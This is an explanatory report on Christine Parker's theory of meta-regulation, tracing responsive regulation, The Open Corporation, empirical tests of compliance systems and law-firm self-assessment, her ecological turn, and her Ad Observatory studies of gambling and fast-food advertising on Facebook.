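# Christine Parker's Meta-Regulation and The Open Corporation in AI Governance

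## The Open Corporation and the idea of regulating self-regulation (1992 to 2002)

Meta-regulation is the regulation of self-regulation. A company keeps its own rules, staff and procedures for meeting its legal and social responsibilities, and the law requires it to run, evaluate and report on these controls so that outsiders can check the results. The idea comes from the study of business regulation, where the usual examples are pollution, workplace safety and consumer protection. Scholars have since used it in arguments about automated decisions, online platforms and AI companies. Its best-known early statement is Christine Parker's 2002 book *The Open Corporation*.

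Parker is a professor at Melbourne Law School and a chief investigator in an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. She earned her doctorate at the Australian National University and has worked on lawyers' ethics, competition and consumer law, the food system and, more recently, the digital economy, according to her staff profile, *Professor Christine Parker*.

Parker starts from the near-paradox that the law creates companies to make profit and then asks them to treat workers well, spare the environment and compete fairly, all of which can reduce profit, at least in the short term. She observed in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021) that "regulation" suggests outsiders must force companies to behave, while "compliance" suggests outsiders can trust them to. Regulators cannot do all the forcing, because an agency may have few inspectors and no authority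 to read every set of books. What happens between visits therefore depends on how the company manages itself, including who is responsible for noticing faults and whether anyone senior listens. Large organisations can manage themselves, but they can also spread responsibility until nobody is accountable. Parker complained in *Meta-regulation* (2002), the book's ninth chapter, that law was "desperately short" of techniques for dealing with either fact.

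### Responsive regulation

Parker built on the theory of enforcement in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulators and scholars had long disputed whether companies obey only under threat of punishment or also respond to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that each side was right about some companies some of the time, and that a regulator should therefore start with persuasion and escalate to punishment when a company does not cooperate.

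Much of Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence came from Braithwaite's fieldwork in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. For-profit nursing homes quite often agreed to expensive changes, even where the authorities never prosecuted. Their managers said that the law required the changes, or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. Other owners set a low minimum standard of care and made as much profit as they could while meeting it. One administrator, whom Braithwaite watched for three days, was by turns caring, dictatorial and hard-headed about money. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that these data do not show how common each motive is. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that motives mix, within an industry and within a single person, because a regulator seldom knows in advance which motive is dominant.

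Persuasion alone fails with a company that cares only about money, but relying only on punishment insults managers who would have complied anyway and teaches an industry to fight back. Punishment is also expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. The political scientist John Scholz had already combined the two approaches by modelling regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, although both do better if they cooperate than if they fight. When the same players meet repeatedly, a rule called tit-for-tat does well. The regulator cooperates first, retaliates when the company cheats, and forgives once the company stops. Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that this rule also suits companies motivated by conscience, since the regulator begins by treating them as trustworthy. They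 admit that it works badly where the two sides meet only once, as in many frauds.

The enforcement pyramid applies this rule by ordering regulators' responses from mildest to most severe. Parker's version has six levels. Advice, persuasion and education form the base. Above them come negotiation and settlement, then notices, warning letters and administrative penalties, then civil penalties, then criminal prosecution, and at the top the loss of the company's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite's original also had six levels, but it split the top into suspending a licence and revoking it. The pyramid narrows because regulators should need each higher level less often.

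An example with invented figures shows why the middle levels matter. Suppose a company saves $200,000 by breaking a safety rule, and the regulator's only penalty is to close the company, which would cost it $50 million. A government is very unlikely to close a company for so small an offence, so the company puts the chance at one in a thousand. The expected penalty is then $50,000, which is less than the saving, so breaking the rule pays. If the regulator can also impose a $400,000 fine, and has a three in four chance of doing so, the expected penalty rises by $300,000 to $350,000, and complying becomes cheaper than breaking the rule.

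The threat of closure is still useful because a company rich enough to treat fines as a running cost needs something worse to fear. Escalation also removes the incentive that flat penalties give a company to hold out and bargain over the terms of its compliance, because delay costs more than it saves when penalties rise with each refusal. A credible threat of the most severe penalties therefore makes it rational to settle matters at the base of the pyramid, where both sides spend least. It also reassures honest companies. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who had worked in American price control during the Second World War and estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey as long as the threat to the 5 per cent was credible.

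Those percentages are one official's impression. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as stopping production on an oil rig or revoking a broadcaster's licence. They call these agencies "benign big guns". The pattern fits the theory, but timidity or too much friendliness with the industry would explain it equally well, so it is weak evidence on its own.

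Friendliness between regulators and companies is the theory's weak spot. Officials who cooperate with the same companies for years may come to see things as the companies do, or may take favours. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which includes public interest groups in the dealings between regulator and company so that an outsider can see what is agreed and object. Braithwaite warns in *Responsive regulation*, a short later statement of the theory, that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Parker gives tripartism as much weight as the pyramid, which she points out fills only one chapter of the 1992 book.

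Another chapter describes "enforced self-regulation", which is even closer to what Parker later proposed. A company writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to.

### What has to happen inside the company

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote mainly about what regulators should do, while Parker asked what a large company would have to be like for persuasion and outside pressure to change anything inside it. In *Meta risk management and tax system integrity*, Braithwaite and Williams trace the idea of monitoring a company's self-monitoring to Peter Grabosky, who wrote of "meta-monitoring" in 1995. They call Parker's book, then still forthcoming, the most sustained development of the idea.

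Parker based the book on interviews and set out her method in *Appendix* (2002). She spoke at length, without a fixed questionnaire, to regulators and to the people who run companies' compliance systems in four fields: sexual harassment, consumer protection and antitrust, financial services, and the environment. She interviewed only in Australia for the first two fields, and also in England, Germany, Switzerland and the United States for the other two. She also took part in the activities of the Association for Compliance Professionals of Australia for four years and drew on other scholars' studies. She found interviewees by asking regulators who the leading practitioners were, searching the literature for companies likely to show best practice, and asking the people she met to suggest others. Such a sample can show what good compliance work looks like and where its practitioners struggle,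 but not how often ordinary companies manage it. Much of the testimony about the admired systems also came from people who ran them.

Spender (2002) reports in *Book Review* that Parker thinks it too simple to say companies obey only when the likely penalty outweighs the gain, a worry she raises early in the book. In her view, companies also want to look legitimate, and they respond to shame and bad publicity. Some influential managers care about doing right for its own sake, and in some companies compliance has become so ordinary that nobody considers the alternative.

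Parker contrasts the calculating company with her ideal, the open corporation, whose internal decisions regulators, staff and affected people can influence and contest. She uses the word "permeability" to mean the degree to which outside values and complaints reach and change those decisions. She takes her model of democracy from the philosopher Philip Pettit and does not ask companies to hold elections. In Pettit's "contestatory" democracy, a decision is legitimate if people can challenge it afterwards, in a forum and by a procedure that all concerned accept.

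In *The potential for self-regulation* (2002), Parker suggests that companies reach this condition in three phases: they commit to responding to a social or legal responsibility, acquire the skills and knowledge to do so, and institutionalise the purpose by making it part of how the whole company works. Each phase is a decision point at which outsiders can change what the company does. The effort can also stall at each phase, so outsiders have to intervene again at the next one.

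The compliance managers Parker interviewed were clear that commitment to compliance depends on the chief executive and sometimes the board. They also told her that it rarely arises spontaneously. Parker reports in *Cultivating self-regulation leadership* (2002) that the usual prompt is a regulatory disaster or a public relations crisis, either in the company itself or in one close to it, such as a parent or a competitor. Commitment was most robust in firms that then decided to make leadership in compliance part of their identity. If Parker is right about the prompt, voluntary responsibility depends a good deal on outsiders catching and publicising failures.

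A shaken board often starts by issuing a general policy with no steps, standards or incentives. In the second phase, the company adds these, generally by setting up a compliance department. In *Self-regulation methodology and social harmony* (2002), Parker writes that compliance managers like to see themselves as a bridge between society's values and the business, a hope she finds often naive. They work where profit and responsibility conflict, and many must eventually fight the company's power structure, give in to it, or leave.

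Parker relies heavily on environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance officers because they can raise outside demands in meetings that no regulator attends. Their loyalty is divided by design, since they must be close enough to the business to be useful and independent enough to tell it no. *Model Corporate Citizens* (2002) argues that they should use conflict, rather than smooth it over, to make managers criticise their own conduct and to bring the views of affected people into the discussion. Parker also warns that both governments and top management tend to hand the whole problem to compliance staff and consider it dealt with.

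Self-regulation also goes wrong when a company adds a compliance system without changing its culture, and the institution's morality overrides its employees' scruples. Parker devotes a chapter to such problems and traces the failures of Monsanto and Shell to faults in their self-regulation. Spender thought these cases better reading than the book's many examples of good corporate citizens. They also give the argument examples of serious failure, which the interviews could not provide because they sampled best practice.

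Permeability comes in at the third phase, and Parker (2002) gives three strategies for it in *The three strategies of ‘permeability’ in the open Corporation*. One is to build the company's integrity from the bottom up, on the values and identities that employees already have. Another is to open the company outwards by having managers report to affected people on how self-regulation is going, consult them, and enable them to challenge decisions. The last is that routine management should include procedures that bring problems to light, so that the company learns from them and responds.

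Parker wanted the law to require companies to open themselves to outsiders. Companies above a certain size would have to adopt "access to justice plans" setting out how people affected by their power can complain and obtain redress. A court reviewing a plan would point out where the company had failed and send the matter back to it to find its own solution.

### The triple loop

A company could in principle do all of this and still judge its own performance too generously. Parker's answer is the triple loop, a layer of law that requires companies to evaluate and report on their self-regulation so that regulators can judge whether public goals are being met. The goals she lists are substantive, such as safe workplaces, equal opportunity and a better natural environment, so a certificate that a compliance system exists would not satisfy her. Braithwaite and Williams call the regulator's task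 meta-evaluation, the evaluation of a company's evaluation of itself.

This division of labour lets the company decide how to put its legal responsibilities into practice, and which values to follow where society has not reached agreement. In return, the company has to show its reasoning and results to people who may disagree with them.

The scheme depends on candour, but companies have a reason to avoid it because an honest internal review can become evidence against them in court. Parker therefore proposed an immunity, similar to the privilege that protects legal advice, to keep the results of a company's self-evaluation out of litigation. Spender found this "a little dangerous" because it creates stores of information that no judge can examine. She was also uneasy about the justice plans, under which courts would check the procedure and leave the substance of people's rights largely to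 the company. Both objections have force, since Parker's own theory rests on people being able to contest what companies do, and an injured customer who cannot see the company's review has little evidence to use. Parker later took a firmer position, at least on rights. In a 2007 chapter, summarised in Professional Standards Councils' *Meta-regulation*, she required meta-regulation to recognise both the procedural and the substantive rights of customers, employees and communities, and accepted that most corporate social responsibility schemes might have little to do with meta-regulation.

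Parker also argues that meta-regulation needs a strong state that can check and punish companies, and a strong civil society, with groups that care about the public interest and have the means to press for it. Companies must have the capacity to do the right thing. Behind the incentives and lesser penalties there must be what Parker calls "corporate capital punishment", the power to take away a company's licence. She later concluded that these conditions are often missing in practice.

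### An underpaying restaurant chain

In her 2021 chapter, Parker imagines a celebrity chef whose restaurants underpay their staff. The wage regulator lacks the influence to make the chef care about accounting systems, and it may lack both the people and the authority to go through all the books. She uses the case to show what third parties can add to a regulator's efforts. The sorting into loops that follows and its payroll details are this report's additions, meant only to illustrate how the layers could fit together.

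In the first loop, the chain fixes the fault by working out what it owes each cook and waiter, paying them, and correcting the payroll. If it stops there, the same underpayment may well happen again next year, because nobody has asked what caused it.

In the second loop, the chain reviews its own system. It may find that the payroll software pays for rostered hours even when the kitchen stays open an hour later, that head office rewards restaurant managers for low wage bills, or that complaints about pay go to the manager who set the roster. Parker's three phases apply here too. First, the chef has to commit to paying properly, most likely after a scandal. Next, somebody who understands wage law has to take charge of payroll, with the authority to overrule restaurant managers. Finally, checking hours has to become as routine as checking the fridges. Permeability would mean that a dishwasher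 can dispute a payslip without risking the next shift, and that the dispute can change how the whole chain records hours.

The law and outsiders make up the third loop. The law would require the chain to test its payroll at set intervals and report how many people it had underpaid, by how much, and how quickly it had paid them back. The regulator could then compare the report with door logs or the staff's own notes for a sample of shifts, which needs far fewer inspectors than a full audit. The union can check the report against what its members say and make any mismatch public. Banks and institutional investors cannot order anyone to pay wages, but they can withhold money until every restaurant has proper systems, and customers can eat elsewhere. Parker expects this kind of pressure to affect the whole industry, well beyond what inspections could achieve.

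If the chef still refuses, the regulator moves up the pyramid, starting with advice and a negotiated repayment plan, then formal notices, then civil penalties and prosecution. The last step is to take away the chain's permission to trade. If no authority can do this, the chef can keep paying the fines whenever they cost less than the wages.

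## How the theory was tested and revised (2002 to 2023)

Parker interviewed leading practitioners, so her evidence could not show how ordinary companies would behave. Spender, who reviewed *The Open Corporation* in the *UNSW Law Journal*, was wary of optimism on that point. She wrote that some company lawyers had been "grumpy for a long time" about corporate social responsibility. Scholars had argued for years that companies owe something to workers and communities, but company law had changed only superficially. Parker wanted companies to publish reliable information about how they manage their responsibilities, so that investors who care could act on it. Spender was sceptical at first because listed Australian companies did not yet disclose even basic facts about their governance, but she recommended the book as a practical plan. Over the next two decades Parker tested parts of that plan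 and came to think that it did not reach far enough.

### Compliance systems in large businesses

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which polices price-fixing and misleading advertising, had been pressing companies to regulate themselves since 1991. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 of them and took 20 to court. It could not prosecute most offenders, so it made a compliance programme a condition of almost every settlement. It also persuaded the courts to set larger penalties where a company had no working programme.

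In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen, a political scientist at the University of Aarhus, measured how far companies had put compliance systems in place. They approached 2,321 of the largest Australian businesses and received 999 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 43 per cent, after an average of 29 telephone calls per questionnaire. They addressed the questionnaire to the most senior person responsible for the area of law being studied. It asked 21 yes-or-no questions, which were specific enough to make a flattering answer harder to give.

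| What the business had | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| A clear system for customer complaints | 91% |
| A written policy on complying with competition and consumer law | 45% |
| Written policies to protect internal whistleblowers | 43% |
| Substantial training in this law for new employees | 28% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Compliance indicators in the corporate plan | 20% |
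| Employees disciplined for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Nearly half of the businesses had a quarter or fewer of the elements, and only 6 per cent had more than three quarters. Parker and Nielsen called most of the systems "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". The pattern makes commercial sense, because a company loses customers if it ignores complaints but may lose money if it stops its managers from fixing prices. The figure for discipline is harder to interpret than Parker and Nielsen suggest, because a company without breaches has nobody to discipline. That explanation does not apply to the low figures for training and reporting.

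Businesses that the ACCC had investigated had more of every part of a compliance system except complaints handling, even after Parker and Nielsen allowed for size, industry and attitudes. They attribute this to enforcement. However, they surveyed each company only once, so some may have built their systems before the investigation. The replies may also be skewed, because only 20 per cent of the companies listed as enforcement targets in the ACCC's annual reports answered, and those that had reformed may have been more willing to do so. An earlier round of 100 interviews with ACCC staff, lawyers, advisers and business people makes enforcement the likelier cause. The lawyers said that clients usually upgraded their programmes after "a brush with the ACCC" and saw little need to otherwise.

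It is harder to tell whether the systems change conduct. Companies whose systems had more elements also reported better day-to-day management of compliance, but the same person answered both sets of questions, and someone who thinks well of the company may rate it favourably on both. Court records show how little a programme can achieve. Managers at fire-protection firms in Queensland took part in a cartel while their companies had manuals on competition law. When one company began training its managers in 1995, one of them missed the session and continued to attend cartel meetings until May 1997. The managers who attended the training did not tell the company's lawyer about their part in the cartel.

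Judges and the ACCC saw through such programmes, but only after a breach. Parker and Nielsen concede that assessing a system in advance is much harder, because a good system fits the risks of a particular company and a checklist cannot measure that fit. Parker had already criticised the ACCC for handling outside reviews of these systems inconsistently. These difficulties are a problem for her triple loop, which requires regulators to judge companies' self-evaluations routinely, not only after a scandal.

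### Law firms that assessed themselves

A scheme for law firms in New South Wales tested the theory more directly. In 2001 the state let law firms become ordinary companies with outside shareholders. In return, each incorporated firm had to appoint a lawyer as a director responsible for "appropriate management systems", which Parliament did not define. The Office of the Legal Services Commissioner, which regulates the state's lawyers and handles complaints, worked with the profession to set ten objectives for these systems. It drew them from common causes of complaint, such as delay, unclear bills, conflicts of interest and poor supervision.

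Fortney and Gordon (2012), in *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive*, describe the procedure. The regulator sends the director a form, the director rates the firm on each objective, and the regulator gives written guidance if the firm falls short. The regulator can also audit firms, and a director who fails to maintain the systems can lose the right to practise.

*Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management* (Parker, Gordon and Mark 2010) began with two rival predictions about self-assessment. Optimists expected it to improve ethical practice, while pessimists expected it to replace professional judgement with "ritualistic and ineffective" box-ticking. The study used the self-assessments of 620 firms and the complaints made to the regulator. Fortney and Gordon report its findings, taking the figures from a 2009 working paper. Complaint rates fell by two-thirds after a firm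 first assessed itself, and firms that had assessed themselves received complaints at one-third of the rate of firms that had not incorporated. In their first self-assessment, 62 per cent of firms judged that they met all ten objectives, but the score a firm gave itself made little difference to its complaint rate.

Parker and colleagues inferred that firms learned from assessing themselves and that the scores they gave themselves mattered little. However, an earlier study of 200 incorporated firms by Seamus Miller and Matthew Ward had linked high self-ratings with fewer complaints. Fortney's 2012 survey gives some support to the idea that firms learned from self-assessment. Of the 356 directors she approached, all at firms with at least two solicitors, 141 replied. Of these, 84 per cent said their firm had reviewed its policies for the first self-assessment, 71 per cent that it had revised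 its systems or policies, and 47 per cent that it had adopted new ones. The answers were anonymous, but the regulator had invited the directors to take part, so some may have wanted to sound diligent.

Every incorporated firm had to meet the requirement, so the researchers had no exempt incorporated firms for comparison. Firms that choose to incorporate may differ from the rest, or may change their clients and type of work when they incorporate. Parker and colleagues ran statistical tests that they believed ruled out both explanations, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out everything else that changed in those years. Sending the form to firms at randomly chosen dates would have been a much stronger test. The form also came with the threat of an audit, so the figures cannot show whether the form would work alone. That matters less for Parker's theory, which always required both.

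Complaints are also a limited measure of ethics. A client will complain about a late document, but has little reason to complain when the lawyer misleads a court on the client's behalf. Two of the three authors worked for the regulator whose scheme they were judging, and the paper calls its evaluation "preliminary". Still, the fall is so large that some improvement in client service seems likely.

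### Enforcement without political support

Parker argued in *The "compliance" trap* (2006) that penalties alone often fail to produce commitment, because they do not address managers' moral views of their conduct. A skilful regulator can penalise a price-fixer and also tell it that its conduct was morally wrong. The trap comes when the regulator lacks political support for that judgement. Businesses may then see enforcement as unfair, which is likely to weaken their long-term compliance, and big businesses are likely to lobby for a weaker regulator. She thought most regulators would avoid this conflict by enforcing the law "softly", and therefore ineffectively.

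This could explain Ayres and Braithwaite's "benign big guns", agencies that hardly ever used their powers. An agency may have the legal authority to use the sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid but lack the political backing to do so.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, pointed out that researchers had drawn on plenty of evidence in developing responsive regulation but had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They separated two versions of the theory so that they could measure each. One is the tit-for-tat rule behind the enforcement pyramid. The other draws on restorative justice, the practice of bringing wrongdoers to acknowledge and repair the harm they have done. Separating them helps because a company may change its behaviour to escape a fine while its managers resent the law as much as ever, so a test has to measure attitudes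 as well as conduct.

In another article, Parker and Nielsen report that seeing the ACCC as a threat had some influence on how businesses managed compliance. Businesses that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes to the law. Responsive regulation predicts this, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC that way. It is also unclear which caused which, because managers who already approve of a law may be more likely to call its enforcer fair. To show that fair treatment changes attitudes, researchers would need to survey the same managers before and after they dealt with the regulator.

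### Rights and the narrowing of meta-regulation

Critics had meanwhile raised a more basic objection, that law aimed at a company's internal processes lets the company avoid the conflict between its own interests and social values. For example, a company can have an ethics committee and an annual review and still pollute a river. Parker replied in her 2007 chapter by demanding both procedural and substantive rights.

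A procedural right lets someone be heard or challenge a decision, while a substantive right entitles them to a result. People living downstream of a factory who have only procedural rights can attend every consultation and still have dirty water, but if they have only a right to clean water, they may have no way to learn of a leak or hold the factory accountable for it. Parker argued that a law that lets companies avoid accountability does not meet her criteria for meta-regulation.

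The drawback of her reply is that no failed scheme can count against the idea under that definition. Her conditions are more useful for judging a particular scheme than for defending the theory.

By 2021, Parker thought scholars and regulators frequently ignored such conditions and had narrowed meta-regulation to a relationship between one regulator and one company. The company submits its risk management plans, and the regulator only approves and oversees them. The workers, customers and neighbours who were supposed to contest the company's decisions have no part in this process. She attributed the narrowing to restrictive ideas about the rule of law and a reluctance to interfere "too much" in markets.

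The New South Wales scheme fits this description closely. The regulator and the director exchange forms, and clients have little influence beyond complaining. In 2003 the regulator held a forum to decide what the law required. Fortney and Gordon name five invited groups, none of which represented clients: a government department, the solicitors' professional body, their insurer, a quality-assurance board and a training college. The scheme may well have improved service to clients without making law firms open in Parker's sense.

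According to Parker, Steve Tombs and David Whyte criticised negotiation itself, arguing in 2013 that bargaining over compliance tends to depoliticise a real conflict between what businesses do and what the public interest requires. For example, a factory might speed up its production line, which raises profits and injures more workers. An inspector and a manager working to improve the safety system may treat this as a technical problem and never ask whether the owners should be allowed to profit from the extra injuries.

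Parker's answer, which draws on responsive regulation, is that bringing in outsiders adds to the regulator's influence, as in her restaurant example, and that negotiation is also desirable in a democracy if the people affected can take part and contest the outcome. Ayres and Braithwaite insisted on tripartism for this second reason. In the factory, a union would have to take part in the negotiations and have the power to reject the deal. Parker finds that such participation is often missing, so Tombs and Whyte's objection succeeds against much of the practice. It is weaker against the theory, but the theory does not yet explain how the union would get into the negotiations when both the company and the regulator would rather exclude it.

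### The ecological turn

Parker then questioned whether even a well-run open corporation would be enough. With Fiona Haines, a regulation scholar at the University of Melbourne, she developed the idea of ecological regulation, which holds that regulation must fit whole markets within social and ecological limits instead of fixing one harm at a time. For example, every farm in a district can obey the rules on pesticides and waste while the district exhausts its soil. In the case of caged hens, Parker thinks the important question is how governments, industry and campaigners together decide the way hens live, and with what effect, rather than whether a rule covers cages.

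Parker and Haines (2023) applied this to company law in *Reconstituting the Contemporary Corporation through Ecologically Responsive Regulation*. They start from "planetary boundaries", scientists' estimates of how far people can disturb systems such as the climate before endangering the conditions for life. They also count the extraction of personal data for profit among the harms of present-day capitalism. They then examine three ways of combining corporate governance, which works on a company from the inside, with regulation from the outside.

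Parker and Haines link shareholder primacy, the view that directors should pursue profit for shareholders, to what they call instrumental regulation, in which the law corrects one market failure at a time and interferes as little as possible. They grant that such rules have brought lasting benefits. But directors who put profit first have a reason to test the limits of every rule, and each agency deals with only part of the damage.

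Courts have changed this only slightly. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court accepted in principle that directors must have a system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law. Later courts applied the duty only to the worst failures. Australia's corporate regulator has pursued directors who failed to prevent their company's breaches, but mainly for breaches of company law. Parker and Haines see merit in a statute requiring officers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company complies with every law that applies to it.

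Stakeholder governance is paired with responsive regulation. In this pairing, outside pressure pushes companies "beyond compliance", and directors consider workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. *The Open Corporation* takes this approach, so Parker is partly criticising her own earlier work. Parker and Haines observe that businesses press to keep the wider duties voluntary and consistent with profit. The duties end up either vague or, if binding, narrow. For instance, directors may take account of a river only as far as doing so benefits the company. Regulators also still tend to treat nursing homes, pollution and tax as separate problems, and they leave managers to balance profit against damage that no single company's managers see in full.

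Reports on a company's social and environmental record can help, because investors may sell their shares and activists may use the figures in a campaign. But Parker and Haines judge that reporting "in and of itself achieves little" without the threat of a response. Suppose a mining company accurately reports that its emissions rose by 10%. If its lenders charge the same interest, its customers keep buying and no regulator can order it to reduce emissions, the company bears only the cost of producing the report. Spender doubted in 2002 that companies would disclose enough, but even full disclosure would not solve this problem.

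Parker and Haines propose an alternative, ecologically responsive regulation, which would change what companies are for. They take up Colin Mayer's proposal for the British Academy that business should solve the problems of people and planet profitably, and not profit from causing them. They also want the law to support co-operatives, charities and small local businesses, so that the large profit-making company is no longer the default.

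Parker and Haines would have regulators start from the ecological system rather than a list of separate harms. Genetically modified seeds, for example, can solve a pest problem, but some tie farmers to one industry's chemicals and help entrench single-crop farming. Under instrumental regulation, separate bodies would deal with competition, chemical safety and the loss of variety. Parker and Haines would instead begin with the harm that single-crop farming does, and change the rules so that farmers can produce food in other ways.

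Parker and Haines call this a sketch, and it leaves the hardest choices open. They do not explain who would decide whether a company's stated purpose is good enough, or what would happen to a company that adopted one and ignored it. They give no method for turning planetary boundaries, which apply to the whole Earth, into duties for a single company, or for choosing when protecting one system strains another. They would judge each reform by whether it helps to change the system or merely legitimises the present one, but they offer no measure a regulator could use to tell which. Under the 2002 book's proposals, regulators could demand an evaluation of a company's own controls and a report on the results. Parker and Haines have not yet worked out an equivalent for a whole market, which has no single board to sign the report.

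## Parker's work on platforms and automated decisions (2020 to 2026)

A wage inspector who doubts a restaurant's report can check it against payslips and door logs, but nobody outside Facebook has a comparable record of the ads it shows, because each user sees a different set and most ads then disappear. Parker has worked on this problem at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which opened in 2020 with Australian Research Council funding and brings together nine universities. Automated decision-making is the use of software, including AI, to make or shape decisions about people, such as which ads they see.

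### How volunteers make advertising visible

ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory* (2024) lists Parker among the leaders of the centre's project on online advertising. In it, she says that misleading advertising is unlawful, but that there is "no way for a regulator to see what's being advertised" in personal social media feeds. The project aims for observability, which means that outsiders can see what a platform's systems do, at scale and over time, without relying on the platform's own account.

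Some platforms publish searchable libraries of their ads, but these leave out most of what a regulator needs. *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms* (Carah, Hayden and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of Facebook, Instagram, Google search, YouTube, X, Snapchat and TikTok. None kept a lasting public archive of ads or disclosed whom each ad targeted, how many people it reached and what it cost.

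They add that even a complete list would not show how the system works. Advertisers once chose an audience by age, sex or place. Now an advertiser can upload its customer list and have the platform find similar people, or supply pictures, text and buttons and let the software learn which combination works on whom. If an alcohol retailer's most profitable customers are heavy drinkers, the software will look for more people like them, even though nobody chose "heavy drinkers" as a target.

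The Australian Ad Observatory, which began in October 2021, collects Facebook ads from the people who see them instead of relying on the platform to provide them. Adult volunteers answer a short survey covering details such as age and gender, then install a desktop browser plugin. While they use Facebook, the plugin copies everything marked "sponsored" in their news feeds, along with Facebook's explanation of why they are seeing each ad. It takes nothing from their profiles. Researchers can then search the ads by keyword and compare what different groups saw.

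*Addressing the Accountability Gap* (Parker, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the project had collected more than 750,000 ads from more than 2,000 users. ADM+S later put the first phase at 328,107 different ads from 1,909 participants, so the larger figure probably counts every showing of an ad. The plugin cannot record ads on phones, but Parker's January 2025 seminar, *Improving the Observability of Platform-Based Advertising*, lists an app that captures phone screens among the project's methods.

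### The BitStarz advertisements

Australia's Interactive Gambling Act 2001 bans companies from offering online casino games for money to people in Australia, or advertising them there. A company that breaks this law risks a fine of up to A$10.3 million a day. In 2021 the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces the Act, found that the online casino BitStarz was serving Australians. ACMA formally warned it to stop and listed its web address and seven near-identical "mirror" sites for internet providers to block. BitStarz's parent company, Dama N.V. of Curaçao, has received 48 formal warnings from ACMA.

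Parker and colleagues searched the Observatory's collection for words such as "casino", "slots" and "pokie", the Australian word for a slot machine. They traced the advertisers by hand and compared them with ACMA's list. They found four BitStarz ads, which Facebook had shown to at least four users in July and August 2022, after the warning and the blocks. The ads displayed Australian flags, and Facebook explained that the users were seeing them because those users were in Australia.

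The four ads show that the legal ban, the regulator's warning and the platform's own policy all failed in the same case. The study cannot establish how often this happens, because the sample consists of volunteers on desktop computers and the search was preliminary. Parker and colleagues call the findings indicative, but think it likely that many more Australians saw these or similar ads.

This is partly because the casino was abroad. Regulators in the countries that host such casinos refuse to help, so ACMA relies on blocking. ACMA reports that about half of the services it blocks then leave the Australian market, and that most of the others open mirror sites.

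Parker and colleagues also found two gaps in the law as it stood in 2023. ACMA could ask internet providers to block a casino's website, but it had no power to ask Facebook to block an ad for that website. The advertising ban also covered only ads published in Australia, and the Act treated a website as published there only if most of its visitors were likely to be in Australia. Because Australians are a small minority of Facebook's users, Facebook could probably legally publish an ad that would have been illegal on a Melbourne newspaper's website, even when it targeted the ad at people in Australia. ACMA accepted that the definition "potentially" had this effect, although a court might treat Facebook as several regional websites.

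That left Meta, Facebook's owner, to police itself. Its policy required gambling advertisers to follow local law, show that they were licensed or otherwise lawful in the places they targeted, and get Meta's authorisation before advertising. Casey Briggs, an Australian Broadcasting Corporation journalist who co-wrote the paper, reported that Meta had confirmed the advertiser was "authorised" under this policy.

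Meta could have compared the name in the ads with ACMA's public list. Nobody outside the company knows what evidence the advertiser supplied, whether anyone read it, or whether a person or a program made the decision. The policy did not require Meta to approve each ad.

Connecting the case with *The Open Corporation* is this report's reading, and Parker and colleagues do not use the term meta-regulation. Meta had a rule and a procedure, which is self-regulation. No law made it test the procedure or report the results, so the failure came to light only because volunteers had donated their ads. Meta was also not permeable in Parker's sense, since ACMA's findings about BitStarz did not change its decision to authorise the advertiser.

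Parker and colleagues propose four remedies. Platforms should be liable for illegal ads aimed at people in a country if they could know and control whom the ads targeted, wherever the rest of their audience lives. They should have to remove illegal ads quickly once they know of them, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. A platform that publishes a policy against harmful ads but fails to apply it might be liable for misleading conduct. Large platforms should keep a full archive of ads with targeting details, as the European Union also requires.

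These four remedies depend on one another. Without the archive, a duty to remove ads on notice achieves little if the only people who see an ad are the gamblers it attracts. Liability for broken promises could tempt platforms to promise less, so it must be paired with a duty that applies whatever the company's policy says. The archive is the least certain to work, because software can now produce countless variants of an ad, and Parker and colleagues expect that even platforms may be unable to explain why a given person saw a given version.

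### Fast food and young men

A larger study from the same collection shows how observability can inform a policy dispute. In 2024 the Australian government was considering a ban on marketing unhealthy food online, mainly to protect children. In *Unhealthy food advertising on social media*, Northcott, Sievert and colleagues (2025), with Parker as the senior academic, asked who else such a ban might protect.

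They searched a year of donations, from December 2021 to December 2022, for 79 names of top-selling food brands and delivery companies. The search found 1,703 different ads from 141 advertisers, which 367 participants had seen 5,995 times. KFC and McDonald's accounted for a quarter of these sightings.

| Group of participants | Share of all ad sightings | Share of unhealthy food ad sightings |
|---|---|---|
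| Men of all ages | 65% | 79% |
| Everyone aged 18 to 24 | 7% | 19% |
| Men aged 18 to 24 | 5% | 16% |

A few heavy users affect the shares in the last column. One young man, whom the researchers call Jimmy, saw 201 of these ads in about three months, roughly a fifth of all sightings by men his age. The researchers therefore also calculated the proportion of each person's ads that were for unhealthy food. The median for young men was 2.8 per cent, still higher than for any other group. Because 71 per cent of participants saw no such ads, most parents and officials could look at their own feeds and find none.

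Northcott and colleagues warn that the volunteers do not represent all Australians on Facebook. FoodNavigator-Asia's *How digital ad monitoring can help curb unhealthy food marketing* (2025) also reports their view that the study probably underestimates young people's exposure, because it had few young participants and left out phones and platforms such as TikTok. The data cannot show whether advertisers targeted young men or the platform's software selected them without advertisers' instruction. If the software selected them, a rule against advertisers targeting young men would not prevent it.

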